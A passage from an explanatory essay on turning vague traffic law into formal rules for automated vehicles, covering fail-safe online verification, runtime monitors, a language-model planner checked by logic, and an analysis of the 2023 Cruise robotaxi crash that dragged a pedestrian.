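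One way to find values is to look at recorded traffic, as *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) does for four situations. But recordings show a range, and somebody still has to choose a value within it. IEEE's overview quotes studies in which pedestrians averaged 1.5 m/s on an ordinary crossing, while the fastest figure for someone running across a junction was 12.4 m/s, about Usain Bolt's top speed. A car that expected every pedestrian to move that fast would have to drive very slowly past every bus stop, but if it expected 1.5 m/s, it would misjudge anyone who runs.

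The choice of model can also determine who is blamed for a crash. RSS assigns responsibility to whoever failed to make the proper response. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that this can go wrong when a driver helps others by departing from the proper response. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore judges its simulated conflicts by three models of a reference driver, including RSS and a version of the "competent and careful" driver behind the UN regulation.

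### Exceptions, conflicts and open-textured terms

A following distance is fairly easy to formalise because it depends on speeds and lengths. In 2017 Henry Prakken, a specialist in AI and law, studied the Dutch traffic rules to see what else an automated car would have to handle. Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, cite his study to support the point that many traffic rules are more guidance for a situation than rigid commands.

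Dutch traffic law is more precise than most law because people need clear rules to avoid collisions at speed, but it still has many exceptions. Drivers must keep to the right as far as possible, but not in a motorway traffic jam, at a roundabout, or when a police officer directs them elsewhere. The rules also conflict, and the law settles most of these conflicts by ranking the rules. Signs outrank general rules, temporary signs outrank permanent ones, and a police officer's instructions outrank both. So a driver does not break the ban on blocking junctions if an officer stops them in the middle of one. The legislation did not settle one conflict, over who gives way when a driver is reversing, turning or changing lanes, and the Dutch Supreme Court had to decide it in 2002.

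Programmers can handle all this with known methods, either by ranking the rules in the software as the law does or by writing each exception into the rule it limits. Open-textured terms are harder to turn into formulas. Drivers may use the hard shoulder only in an "emergency", for example, and may not make "unnecessary" noise. The duty to keep right "as far as possible" means as far as is reasonable in the traffic at the time, which may be well short of the kerb.

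The broadest of these terms are in Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, which forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. It covers dangerous behaviour that no other rule mentions. It also overrides the other rules whenever following them would be dangerous or obstructive, so each has an unwritten exception. A robot that slows down whenever it is in doubt may break Article 5 by doing so. Police in California once stopped a Google self-driving car doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue of traffic behind it. Google had limited the car's speed for safety, but the police held that it was breaking a state rule against impeding traffic, and Prakken thinks it would have broken Article 5 as well.

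Prakken considered three ways of building a car that obeys such rules. The first is to design out unlawful behaviour beforehand and verify the design, but this has limited value when nobody can predict everything the car will meet. The second is to have the car reason about the law while it drives. It could then apply ranked rules and listed exceptions, but it could not recognise when a situation calls for an exception nobody has programmed, and Dutch court decisions are too few and too varied to teach it how. The third is to train the car on many examples. This may work for a modest system, but it guarantees nothing, and for a robot in everyday life it could require solving the problem of common sense.

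All three approaches need a formal version of the law, even if engineers only use it to test the finished car. Prakken thought the most promising way to handle the vague terms was for government and industry to agree on standards of behaviour. Such a standard only has to describe a way of driving that complies, not everything that "as far as possible" could mean, much as a robot can stay safe by choosing an action that every reading of its rules allows.

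### Filling in the vague words

German law requires drivers to keep a "sufficient" distance. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe how Maierhofer and colleagues made this precise with the help of legal experts. Maierhofer's team drew on court rulings and the half-the-speedometer rule, and wrote the result in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at which times. Yu and colleagues used statistics from hundreds of lane changes by human drivers to work out how far a car has to stray sideways before it typically interferes with others.

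Court rulings have legal authority, but they exist only for disputes that went to court. Driving records cover everyday manoeuvres well but contain few examples of very rare events. They also show what drivers do, which is not always what the law allows.

Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried to formalise every German traffic rule that matters on a motorway. They report the results in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2022). With a law firm and a car manufacturer, they identified more than 160 such rules and formalised 111 of them. Most of the others only define terms. The work required more than 600 terms, and they assumed that the car's sensors could recognise about half of these directly. They left fewer than 60 of the remaining terms without a full definition, about half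 of them because they were vague legal concepts. But these terms appear in many places, so only 62% of the formalised rules were complete.

The German distance rule is hard to formalize because it says drivers must "generally" keep far enough back to stop behind the vehicle ahead, even if it brakes suddenly. "Generally" allows for exceptions, such as driving in a convoy or pulling away in a queue, and no list of them can be complete. Westhofen and colleagues therefore wrote two versions of the rule, one to detect when a car has certainly complied and one to detect when it has certainly broken the rule. In their example, the first makes an exception only for convoys, while the second makes exceptions for convoys and for any speed up to 10 m/s. If a car that isn't in a convoy follows too closely at 5 m/s, neither version applies, so whether it complied is left undecided.

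This solves part of the delivery robot's problem with the plywood and the police tape, because a computer can now detect that a case is unsettled. But it only works for doubts the lawyers already knew about. If a circumstance nobody listed makes close following reasonable at 15 m/s, the software will report a clear violation.

Sartor and Wyner used Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer translates into a logic program, to represent the rules for junctions in the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users. The Code distinguishes what drivers "must" do, usually because a law requires it, from what they "should" do. Under Rule 171, drivers must stop behind the line at a stop sign, which is easy to express in logic. Under Rule 170, they should give way to pedestrians who are crossing or waiting to cross a road the driver is turning into. Sartor and Wyner find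 that such recommendations are often more open-textured. In *Mind the Gaps* (2025), Sartor, Wyner and Contissa used an earlier version of the system to simulate cars and ambulances at two junctions, and left open texture and common sense to future work.

Sartor and Wyner accept that no list of exceptions can be complete, so their newer design lets the car add its own justification while driving, such as taking a patient to hospital. Cameras report any violation to a separate program, the validator, which acts as a police officer or judge. It reviews what the car perceived and how it reasoned, then decides whether to impose a penalty. Each penalty takes points from the car, and the fewer points it has left, the less readily it breaks rules.

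So far this is a proof of concept, and it assumes that the sensors are always right. In the published example, any justification creates an exception to the stop-sign rule, so the logic doesn't determine whether the car's reason is good enough. The car acts on its own judgement, and the validator reviews that judgement afterwards. Weng and colleagues recommended a similar combination in 2009, with rules before an accident and liability after it.

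### The semantic gap

All these projects aim to reduce what *Mind the Gaps*, an unrelated paper with the same title by Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), calls the semantic gap. This is the difference between what people intend a system to do, much of which they never state, and the explicit specification from which engineers build it. Burton and colleagues attribute the gap to unstructured surroundings, complex, hard-to-predict systems, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines.

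Vague traffic laws worked well for a century because human drivers filled in missing details, such as what counts as a "sufficient" distance, without noticing. When nobody is driving, the specification has to include those details. Burton and colleagues point out that the specification must cover every situation, even those in which the car cannot reach a completely safe state.

Machine learning lets a car learn from examples what nobody can write down. Engineers no longer have to specify the behaviour, but they now have to show that the learned behaviour is what they intended. Burton and colleagues call this trade-off a "no free lunch" effect. A trained system might rate an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks identical to a human, it might give 26% for a person and 67% for a road sign.

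They also list ways to narrow the gap, each with a drawback. A smaller operating domain means the car does less of what people wanted. Manufacturers can also restrict machine learning to narrow tasks and check its results with other sensors, but then the car needs more parts and costs more.

*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) describes a related gap between two bodies of law. Rules for manufacturers, such as how to build brakes, are technical and precise, while rules for drivers, such as when to brake, are vague because they have to suit unforeseen circumstances. An automated car has to comply with both, but the rules for drivers assume a human driver. The Highway Code tells drivers to use all their mirrors effectively, which means little for a car with rear-facing sensors. British drivers also have to make sure that children wear their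 seat belts. Without a driver, that duty could pass to an adult passenger or to the car, which might stay stationary until every belt is fastened. Lawmakers have to choose, and engineers cannot work out which option they will prefer by analysing the present wording.

Colleagues can use the same word and mean different things by it. Westhofen et al. give the example of a lawyer who counts trams and trains as vehicles and an engineer who trains the car's vision only on pictures of road vehicles. Even if the formula for following a vehicle is perfect, the car may drive too close to a tram. They call this the congruence problem. Two people's interpretations are congruent if every word they share refers to the same set of things for both of them. They expect never to achieve this fully for traffic rules, so they aim for a car that rarely classifies its own driving as lawful when a lawyer would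 not.

### Visible assumptions and unforeseen cases

Traffic rules are well worth formalising even though the formulas will never be complete. A regulator who reads that a car follows at 22 m because it can brake at 6 m/s² can ask for the brake tests or object that the figure is too optimistic for a wet road. Nobody can inspect in this way how a human driver judges a safe distance or how a neural network computes one. A computer can check thousands of test runs against a formula and find contradictions between rules before a car meets them on the road. If accident data show that cars ahead often brake at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the manufacturer can change one number in every car it has sold.

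Many of the gaps that formulas close are Hart-style gaps, which somebody can settle by decree. A committee can set b_max, a court can rule on who gives way, and a ministry can decide who checks the seat belts. These decisions may be bad, but people can criticize and revise them.

A formula returns an answer whenever it has its inputs, so the distance rule itself gives no warning when a situation is one that nobody foresaw. Suppose the car ahead runs into a stalled lorry and stops within a few metres. The 22 m gap counted as safe until the moment of impact, but the car behind may need 47 m to stop. Or suppose a mattress slides off the roof of the car ahead. The software may treat the mattress as the vehicle in front, with a speed and a braking limit that make no sense for a mattress, or it may keep measuring the distance to the car and ignore the mattress.

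A car doesn't need to identify a mattress as a mattress if it brakes for anything solid in its lane. But it still has to recognise that the mattress is solid, and the driver behind must have kept a safe distance.

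## Always keeping a proven way to stop

Braking for an unidentified object only helps if the car still has room to stop. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) built software that lets a car in ordinary traffic continue only while it has a backup path, already checked, that ends in a safe state. Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff published the method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. They call it online verification because the car's computer checks each plan during the drive. It is probably the best engineering case that a robot can fail safely in an unstructured environment.

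### The algorithm

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the algorithm in detail. Several times a second, the computer goes through these steps:

1. It predicts every place that each other road user could reach over the next few seconds by any movement that physics and traffic law allow.
2. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path, based on what the others will most likely do.
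3. The software finds the last moment on that path at which the car could still get out of trouble. From there it plans a fail-safe path, by braking or swerving, that ends in a safe state.
4. It checks that the car will not enter any place where another road user could be at the same time, either on the planned path up to that moment or on the fail-safe path.
5. If both parts pass, the car follows the combined path. If not, it stays on the last combined path that passed, including the fail-safe part.

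According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the prediction covers three to six seconds. To compute it fast enough, the researchers use simplified models of cars and pedestrians that can move more freely than real ones. The predicted areas are therefore larger than necessary, which errs on the side of safety.

The fail-safe path must leave the car able to avoid a collision indefinitely, not just for a few seconds. A car doing 15 m/s towards a wall 5 m away has not hit anything yet, but it will. Pek and Althoff write F(t) for the set of states in which the car touches no place that others could occupy at time t. S(t) is the set of states in F(t) from which the car can stay in F at every later time. The fail-safe path must end in S(t). Computing all of S(t) is too slow, so the software uses a part of it that it can find quickly. In that part, the car is far enough behind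 the vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it by braking or changing lanes, even if that vehicle makes an emergency stop.

A short proof shows that the car always has a way to reach a safe state. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. Later, while it is following a path that passed the safety check, it checks a new one. If the new path passes, the car has a new path with a safe end, and if it fails, the car can still follow the old path to its safe end.

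The software has to keep producing new proofs for the car to carry on, much as the signaller has to keep the cable taut to hold the semaphore arm at clear. If a strange obstacle, a bug in the planner or a calculation that finds no answer prevents a new proof, the car stops, just as a snapped cable returns the signal to stop. The car doesn't need a detector for unsettled cases as long as they make the check fail.

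### Tests in a BMW

Pek and Althoff tested the method in 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they gave the car a malicious planner that chose random speeds and made it swerve from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle. After seven seconds it switched to the fail-safe path and stopped directly in front of the dummy. In another experiment, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder.

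The BMW stayed safe in every experiment. The 127 runs showed that a real car can follow the emergency paths and that its safety need not depend on a good planner, but they were far too few to establish a low accident rate.

Pek and Althoff also measured how often their safety system would intervene, since one that kept braking for no reason would be useless. In March 2019, people drove the BMW four times along a 17 km route near Munich in afternoon traffic. Pek and Althoff then ran the software on the recordings, treating the driver's inputs as the planned path. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64%. They examined each failure by hand and judged 47 justified.

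| Why the check failed | Failed checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| The car's picture of its surroundings was very uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| The prediction did not include right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The software failed to compute a path that existed | 14 | No |
| A vehicle ahead drove off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

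The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. That is a good result for 2019, but a person was driving, so we don't know how the drivers behind would have reacted to the extra braking. For the *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper, the team built simulations from traffic they had recorded in Munich. Althoff told TUM that the software prevented accidents in these simulations without making the car drive any worse.

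### Language models and hidden cyclists

Since the check works with any planner, it has become more useful as planners have become harder to inspect. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) used a language model as the planner. The model receives a written description of the traffic and ranks three actions, such as slowing down in the same lane. The software translates each action into logic and takes the first that passes the check, or the fail-safe path if none does. In 800 recorded city scenes, at least one of the three actions passed 99.8% of the time, and the fail-safe path covered the rest. The test excluded traffic rules because many of the human drivers in the recordings had broken them.

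When Lin and colleagues added the traffic rules to one scene, no suggested action was lawful. The car was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s and could keep a safe distance from the car ahead only by braking abruptly, which German law forbids without a reason. They had defined a "reason" as carrying out a fail-safe manoeuvre, so the car could stop. This definition sensibly closes a gap of the kind Hart described, but it also makes every false alarm a lawful reason to brake.

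Other work deals with road users hidden from the sensors. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they come into its field of view, which doesn't help with a cyclist behind a lorry. Koschi and Althoff (2020) added phantom vehicles to the prediction wherever a real one might be hidden, but a car may then slow down for every parked van.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) presents a planner meant to reduce this caution. It mentions collisions in San Francisco in which Waymo's driverless taxis hit a car hidden by a bus and a cyclist hidden by a delivery truck. The planner builds a tree of possible futures. On the best-case branch, nobody emerges from the hidden area and the car keeps moving, but the planner must also have a safe response for the branches on which somebody does. It takes into account what the car will be able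 to see further along and what can be ruled out when nothing appears. For example, if no car has come out from behind a truck for two seconds, there cannot have been a fast one just behind it. At a simulated junction, the car drove less cautiously than with earlier methods and kept its guarantee against collisions. The guarantee still assumes that hidden road users obey the rules and that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight.

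### A simple controller that can take over

Many robots use a simpler arrangement than the Munich software. A complex controller, perhaps a neural network, does the robot's normal work. A second controller can do little more than stop the robot, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify. A runtime monitor switches to the simple controller when the robot gets close to a limit. This arrangement, often called a Simplex architecture, is attractive because nobody has to prove anything about the complex controller.

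The monitor must switch to the simple controller while the robot still has room to stop. If the simple controller needs two metres to stop the robot, switching one metre from a wall is too late. Nyberg and colleagues explain that a car's monitor can check for collisions under worst-case assumptions or apply a simpler test, such as the safe distance in RSS. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each part of a car's decision software to supply a fail-safe path along with its planned one, so that a fallback is ready whichever part is controlling the car.

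*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applied the idea to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The robot navigates with standard packages from the Robot Operating System (ROS), which companies and laboratories widely use to connect a robot's software components. These packages estimate the robot's position and plan its path probabilistically, and sensor noise or a poor estimate can occasionally lead to an unsafe movement.

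The safety system's only rule is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. A small separate program receives the laser scanner's readings, and its only function is to request a stop if something is too close. Another program, between the navigation software and the motors, passes speed commands on unchanged until it receives a stop request, then replaces them all with zero. The contrarian robot in the Utrecht proof could not defeat this kind of monitor, because the monitor acts on the finished command.

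Benjumea and colleagues verified the stopping program with a model checker, which explores every possible run of a program. They used a second tool to prove that a stop request always overrides the navigation software. They sent the robot round three inspection points in a simulated nuclear waste store. The safety system stopped the robot so often that they had to adjust the navigation settings, and the system still intervened several times afterwards. In the laboratory they moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time.

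The model checker proved less than the rule requires. It cannot handle deadlines, so "immediately" in the rule was replaced with "eventually". An eventual stop may be too late, since even a robot that reacts instantly and brakes at 2 m/s² needs more than 5 cm to stop from any speed above about 0.45 m/s. The proof also covers only the program's "beliefs", the facts it has stored. It shows that whenever the program has recorded that an obstacle is too close, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. But the program records the stop after sending the stop command, so the proof would hold even if the brakes had failed.

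The two systems also ran on the same computer and used the same scanner, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues present the robot as a proof of concept and want separate hardware for a real installation. They note that a simple cut-off switch could enforce the current rule. The verified program would be more useful for harder fallbacks they have not yet built, such as returning to a door.

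### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Its brakes take 0.3 s to respond and then slow it by 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

10 × 0.3 + 10² / (2 × 6) = 3 + 8.3 ≈ 11.3 m

A pedestrian is standing at the kerb 10 m ahead, one step from the car's path. Traffic law generally forbids pedestrians to step onto the road away from crossings. If the designers include this rule in the prediction, the pedestrian's predicted positions are all on the pavement, and the plan passes. If they leave it out, the predicted positions include the lane 10 m ahead, and the plan fails by 1.3 m. If the pedestrian does step out at once, the car will still be doing 4 m/s when it hits them.

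The proof can be correct even if an approved plan ends in a crash, because Pek and Althoff guarantee that the car will not cause a collision while everyone else moves lawfully. If there is a crash anyway, they can show that somebody else broke the rules. Similarly, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues write in *No More Traffic Tickets* that engineers can make sure a car obeys the traffic rules, except where other road users break them. This guarantee is valuable to a manufacturer in court, but it is weaker than a promise to fail safely, which is about preventing harm, whoever is to blame. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) calls it an extreme to assume that other road users obey the rules perfectly.

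The Munich researchers reasonably reply that a computer can monitor an assumption once somebody has written it down. Their prediction tool, CommonRoad's *SPOT*, drops an assumption about a particular road user as soon as it detects a violation. Koschi, Pek and colleagues apply this to pedestrians in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*. Their software predicts that a pedestrian will enter the road if they are approaching too fast to stop at the kerb when slowing at an assumed 0.6 m/s². For someone walking at 1.35 m/s, the prediction changes about 1.5 m before the kerb, which gives the car roughly a second's notice.

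But a pedestrian who is standing still gives no such notice. In one recording that Koschi and colleagues used, a pedestrian had just stepped onto the road, and the software predicted that the pedestrian would stop before crossing. It did not predict a full crossing until half a second later, after another step. A car at 10 m/s travels 5 m in that time, and the car in the example was already too close to stop.

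The designers could instead drop the assumption in advance, as Koschi and colleagues suggest for a child playing at the roadside. If they did so for everyone, the car could never go faster than it can stop before reaching the nearest person at the kerb. With the same brakes, the limits (rounded down) would be:

| Distance to the person | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 33 km/h |
| 5 m | 22 km/h |
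| 2 m | 12 km/h |
| 1 m | 7 km/h |

On a busy shopping street, the car would move at little more than walking pace.

Limits on how people can move make this less severe. Koschi and colleagues assume by default that a pedestrian accelerates at no more than 0.6 m/s². A person standing one metre from the car's path would then need 1.8 s to reach it. A car that is 5 m long and starts 10 m away has gone past after 1.5 s, so the plan passes even without the rule about stepping out. The predicted areas contained every recorded position of 389 pedestrians on a street in Zurich, which strongly supports the model, but those people were walking. Someone running after a ball might accelerate at 3 m/s² and cover the metre in 0.8 s, before the car arrives. The software raises its limit when it measures a higher acceleration, but by then the person is already running.

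Engineers can reduce some of the caution by adding rules to the prediction. Right-of-way rules, for example, would have prevented 33 of the false alarms near Munich. But each rule adds an assumption about how other people will behave, and the rules have exceptions. When a police officer waves a driver through a red light, the driver is acting lawfully, but a prediction based only on the lights would leave out that car's path.

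### Missed objects and places to stop

Monitoring an assumption about a pedestrian also requires the car to have detected the pedestrian. The proofs cover only the objects in the car's model of its surroundings, so if the sensors miss someone, the check can pass even with a person in the way. The prediction also depends on how the software classifies the object. If it classes someone on an electric scooter as a pedestrian, it will start by assuming a top speed of 2 m/s, which a scooter easily exceeds. The designers therefore have to decide in advance whether a scooter rider counts as a pedestrian, which is the kind of question Hart asked about roller skates.

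They also have to define the safe state. For Pek and Althoff, it may be a standstill in a suitable area. On a motorway, Lin and colleagues also accept following the vehicle ahead under a verified cruise control. When the car brakes in its own lane, the calculation leaves out the vehicles behind because the law requires them to keep their distance. The definition covers only collisions, so a car stopped across a fire station entrance can count as safe indefinitely.

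Benjumea and colleagues noticed the same difficulty in the simulated waste store, where stopping did not guarantee a safe state because the robot might stop near a hazard. If it stops beside a strong source of radiation and cannot move again, somebody may have to go in and fetch it, even though the robot was sent to keep people out.

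## Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023: a safety manoeuvre that caused harm

A car that has stopped on top of a person should stay where it is, unlike a robot that has stopped beside a source of radiation, which should move on. On 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped with a woman underneath it in San Francisco. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise had designed this manoeuvre to reduce risk after a collision.

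Cruise (2024) published a heavily redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with regulators. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The crash therefore falls under ISO 21448 rather than the standard for malfunctions.

### The crash

Shortly before 9.30 pm, the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her in front of the Cruise car.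 The Nissan's driver fled.

Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from both investigations. The table uses Exponent's figures, except for the first two speeds, which come from his *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time (s) | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
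|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
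| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath | rising to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects a problem with the wheels and begins to stop the car | slowing |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian only if it had commanded the brakes by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Exponent also wrote that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, because braking at that point would have given the car two extra seconds, and it would have stopped well short of her.

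Koopman argues that the car had earlier warnings. Its software had been tracking the pedestrian for more than half a minute, and 4.8 seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. But the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the car's own route, so the car kept accelerating. It had also accelerated while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be out of the lane in time. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California rule on slowing down for pedestrians in crosswalks.

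The Munich software might not have predicted her path either, because its default limit on a pedestrian's acceleration does not cover someone thrown by a car.

### Why the car pulled over

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a part of the software called the collision detection subsystem chose what the car did after a collision. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop and stay put. Exponent's analysis shows how the subsystem arrived at pulling over:

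1. It detected an impact.
2. It classified what the car had hit. Anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object counted as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. This included objects that the software could not identify.
3. It worked out which side of the car the impact was on, using the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was lying so low and so close that the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, could see only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
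4. It estimated how severe the collision was. With a side impact, the estimate came out lower than it would have for a frontal one, and the subsystem chose an "outermost lane stop" instead of an emergency stop.
5. The software looked for a place to make that stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, which would have been acceptable, but the car's map had the edge of the lane labelled wrongly. The software rejected the position and drove on.

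Pulling over makes sense after a side impact, since a car stopped in traffic may block the road or be hit again. Cruise designed the manoeuvre to bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic.

The car stood still for only about a twentieth of a second before it began pulling over, without input from remote assistance staff. Staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps.

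The car might have dragged her much further. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues that its cars would travel up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over, according to Quinn Emanuel. This one stopped after 20 feet because the woman's body was resisting its motion, which made one wheel turn by a different amount from the others. A monitor for malfunctions treated the difference as a loss of driving ability and triggered a stop, although no part was broken.

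If the software had recorded a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop, which could have kept the car still. A correct map alone could also have kept it still, because the car would already have been in an acceptable place to stop. Recognising the woman as a pedestrian would have made no difference, because the subsystem was already treating whatever it had hit as a vulnerable road user.

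### Would better sensing have been enough?

Exponent found that the root cause of the dragging was the car mistaking the collision for a side impact. This suggests that the rules were sound and the car merely misperceived where the woman was. The day after the collision, Cruise's engineers discussed grounding the fleet until they could improve the detection of pedestrians underneath the cars. Vogt and another executive decided against it.

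More sensors under the bumper would probably have helped, but the car already had a lot of evidence. Its left camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. It had also detected the Nissan hitting her a few feet away and then lost track of her, which Koopman compares to forgetting that she was there. A human driver who saw someone knocked down, lost sight of them and then felt a bump would suspect that the person was under the car.

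To test the perception explanation, suppose the car's sensing is perfect. A cyclist falls against the side of the car and slides underneath, just ahead of a rear wheel. The software correctly records a side impact with a vulnerable road user. Unless something else raises the severity estimate, the car follows the rule and pulls over, and the wheel runs over the cyclist. Locating impacts more accurately cannot prevent this, because the side of the impact does not show whether someone is under the car.

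### What counts as minimal risk with a person underneath?

The other explanation is that Cruise had programmed its cars to reach a minimal risk condition without deciding what that meant when a person was under the car. Cruise's own use of the term supports this, because it covered both driving on and stopping. When the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked why the car had moved, Cruise answered that the collision had triggered a minimal risk condition that pulled the car to the side of the road, and that an "additional" one then brought it to rest with the pedestrian underneath.

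The standard definitions did not settle the matter either. California's regulations describe a low-risk condition that a car enters when its driving system fails or a human does not take over, and neither had happened. Koopman points out that the engineering definition refers to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. But the woman had already been hit, and the main danger to her was that the car would move.

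Still, "minimal risk" was not open-textured here in Waismann's sense, because anyone who knew where the pedestrian was would have had no doubt that driving on did not qualify. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise's rules also called for an emergency stop after a frontal impact of this kind. The case was unsettled in the same way as the police tape across the pavement, because the rules led clearly to an action that their makers would reject.

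Under Cruise's rule, one perception error was enough to make the car pull over. If Cruise had instead required the car to stay still after any contact with a vulnerable road user until somebody had established where that person was, the car would have stayed put despite the mistaken side impact and the faulty map. That rule would have needed only the first two steps of the subsystem's reasoning, both of which were correct.

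Waiting would have been acceptable whether the woman was beside the car or under it, at least for the few seconds that remote staff needed to connect. The car failed the first of the four conditions for a fallback to keep a robot safe, because it did not detect that the situation was uncertain. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, and that it not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be underneath. He suggests that Cruise may have favoured moving quickly because the public had criticised its cars for blocking streets.

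Remote staff can be wrong too. Quinn Emanuel quotes an internal Cruise explanation that remote staff had classed the crash as a "minor collision", for which pulling over was permissible. Someone watching a three-second video clip, with traffic queuing behind the car, might have approved the manoeuvre.

The final stop was also harmful, although staying still was the best action available to the car. The car was not in a safe state, because at least one of the woman's legs was under a tyre. Emergency responders arrived about eight minutes after the impact and asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was.

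### The software remedy

Cruise filed a recall on 2 November for all 950 copies of its driverless software that used the subsystem. It updated the subsystem and stated that a car with the new version "would have remained stationary" in the October crash instead of pulling over. Cruise did not specify in the filing whether the new version locates impacts more accurately, which would correct an input to the old rule, or makes cars stay put after more kinds of impact, which would make the rule itself more cautious.

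The filing described the defect as pulling over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". It gave one example, a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. To test a car against this description, an engineer must first decide which response is desirable in each situation.

Cruise estimated that, because of the subsystem, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By October 2023 its cars had driven a little over five million. If such collisions happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in five million miles is about 5% to 39%, so test driving could easily have missed the problem. At the estimated rates, a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would average one to ten such collisions annually, although Vogt called the crash an "edge case".

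The remedy also takes effect only after a collision. If a passenger gets out at the kerb, slips on ice and slides under the stationary car, the subsystem may have no impact to detect, and the car may drive away unless some other check finds the passenger. A broader rule would forbid the car to move until it had confirmed that nobody was underneath. This would cover the woman in San Francisco, the cyclist and the passenger, but the car would need sensors that could detect a person there, and any false alarm would leave it stopped in traffic.

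Even the broader rule would not settle every case. If another vehicle knocks the car onto a level crossing and a train is coming, staying put to look for people underneath could kill the passengers. Cruise's update fixed a known gap and perhaps some similar ones, but the designers would still have to decide what the car should do on the level crossing.

### Aftermath

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and testing, but still let it test with a safety driver (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The DMV found the cars unsafe and held that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video Cruise showed officials the day after the crash ended at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full video over a poor internet connection.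 Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew of it, but the firm did not find evidence establishing that they meant to mislead. Vogt resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. In September 2024 NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reporting (Chapman, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, 2024). NHTSA had also been investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians before a collision, an issue the recall did not address. It closed that investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

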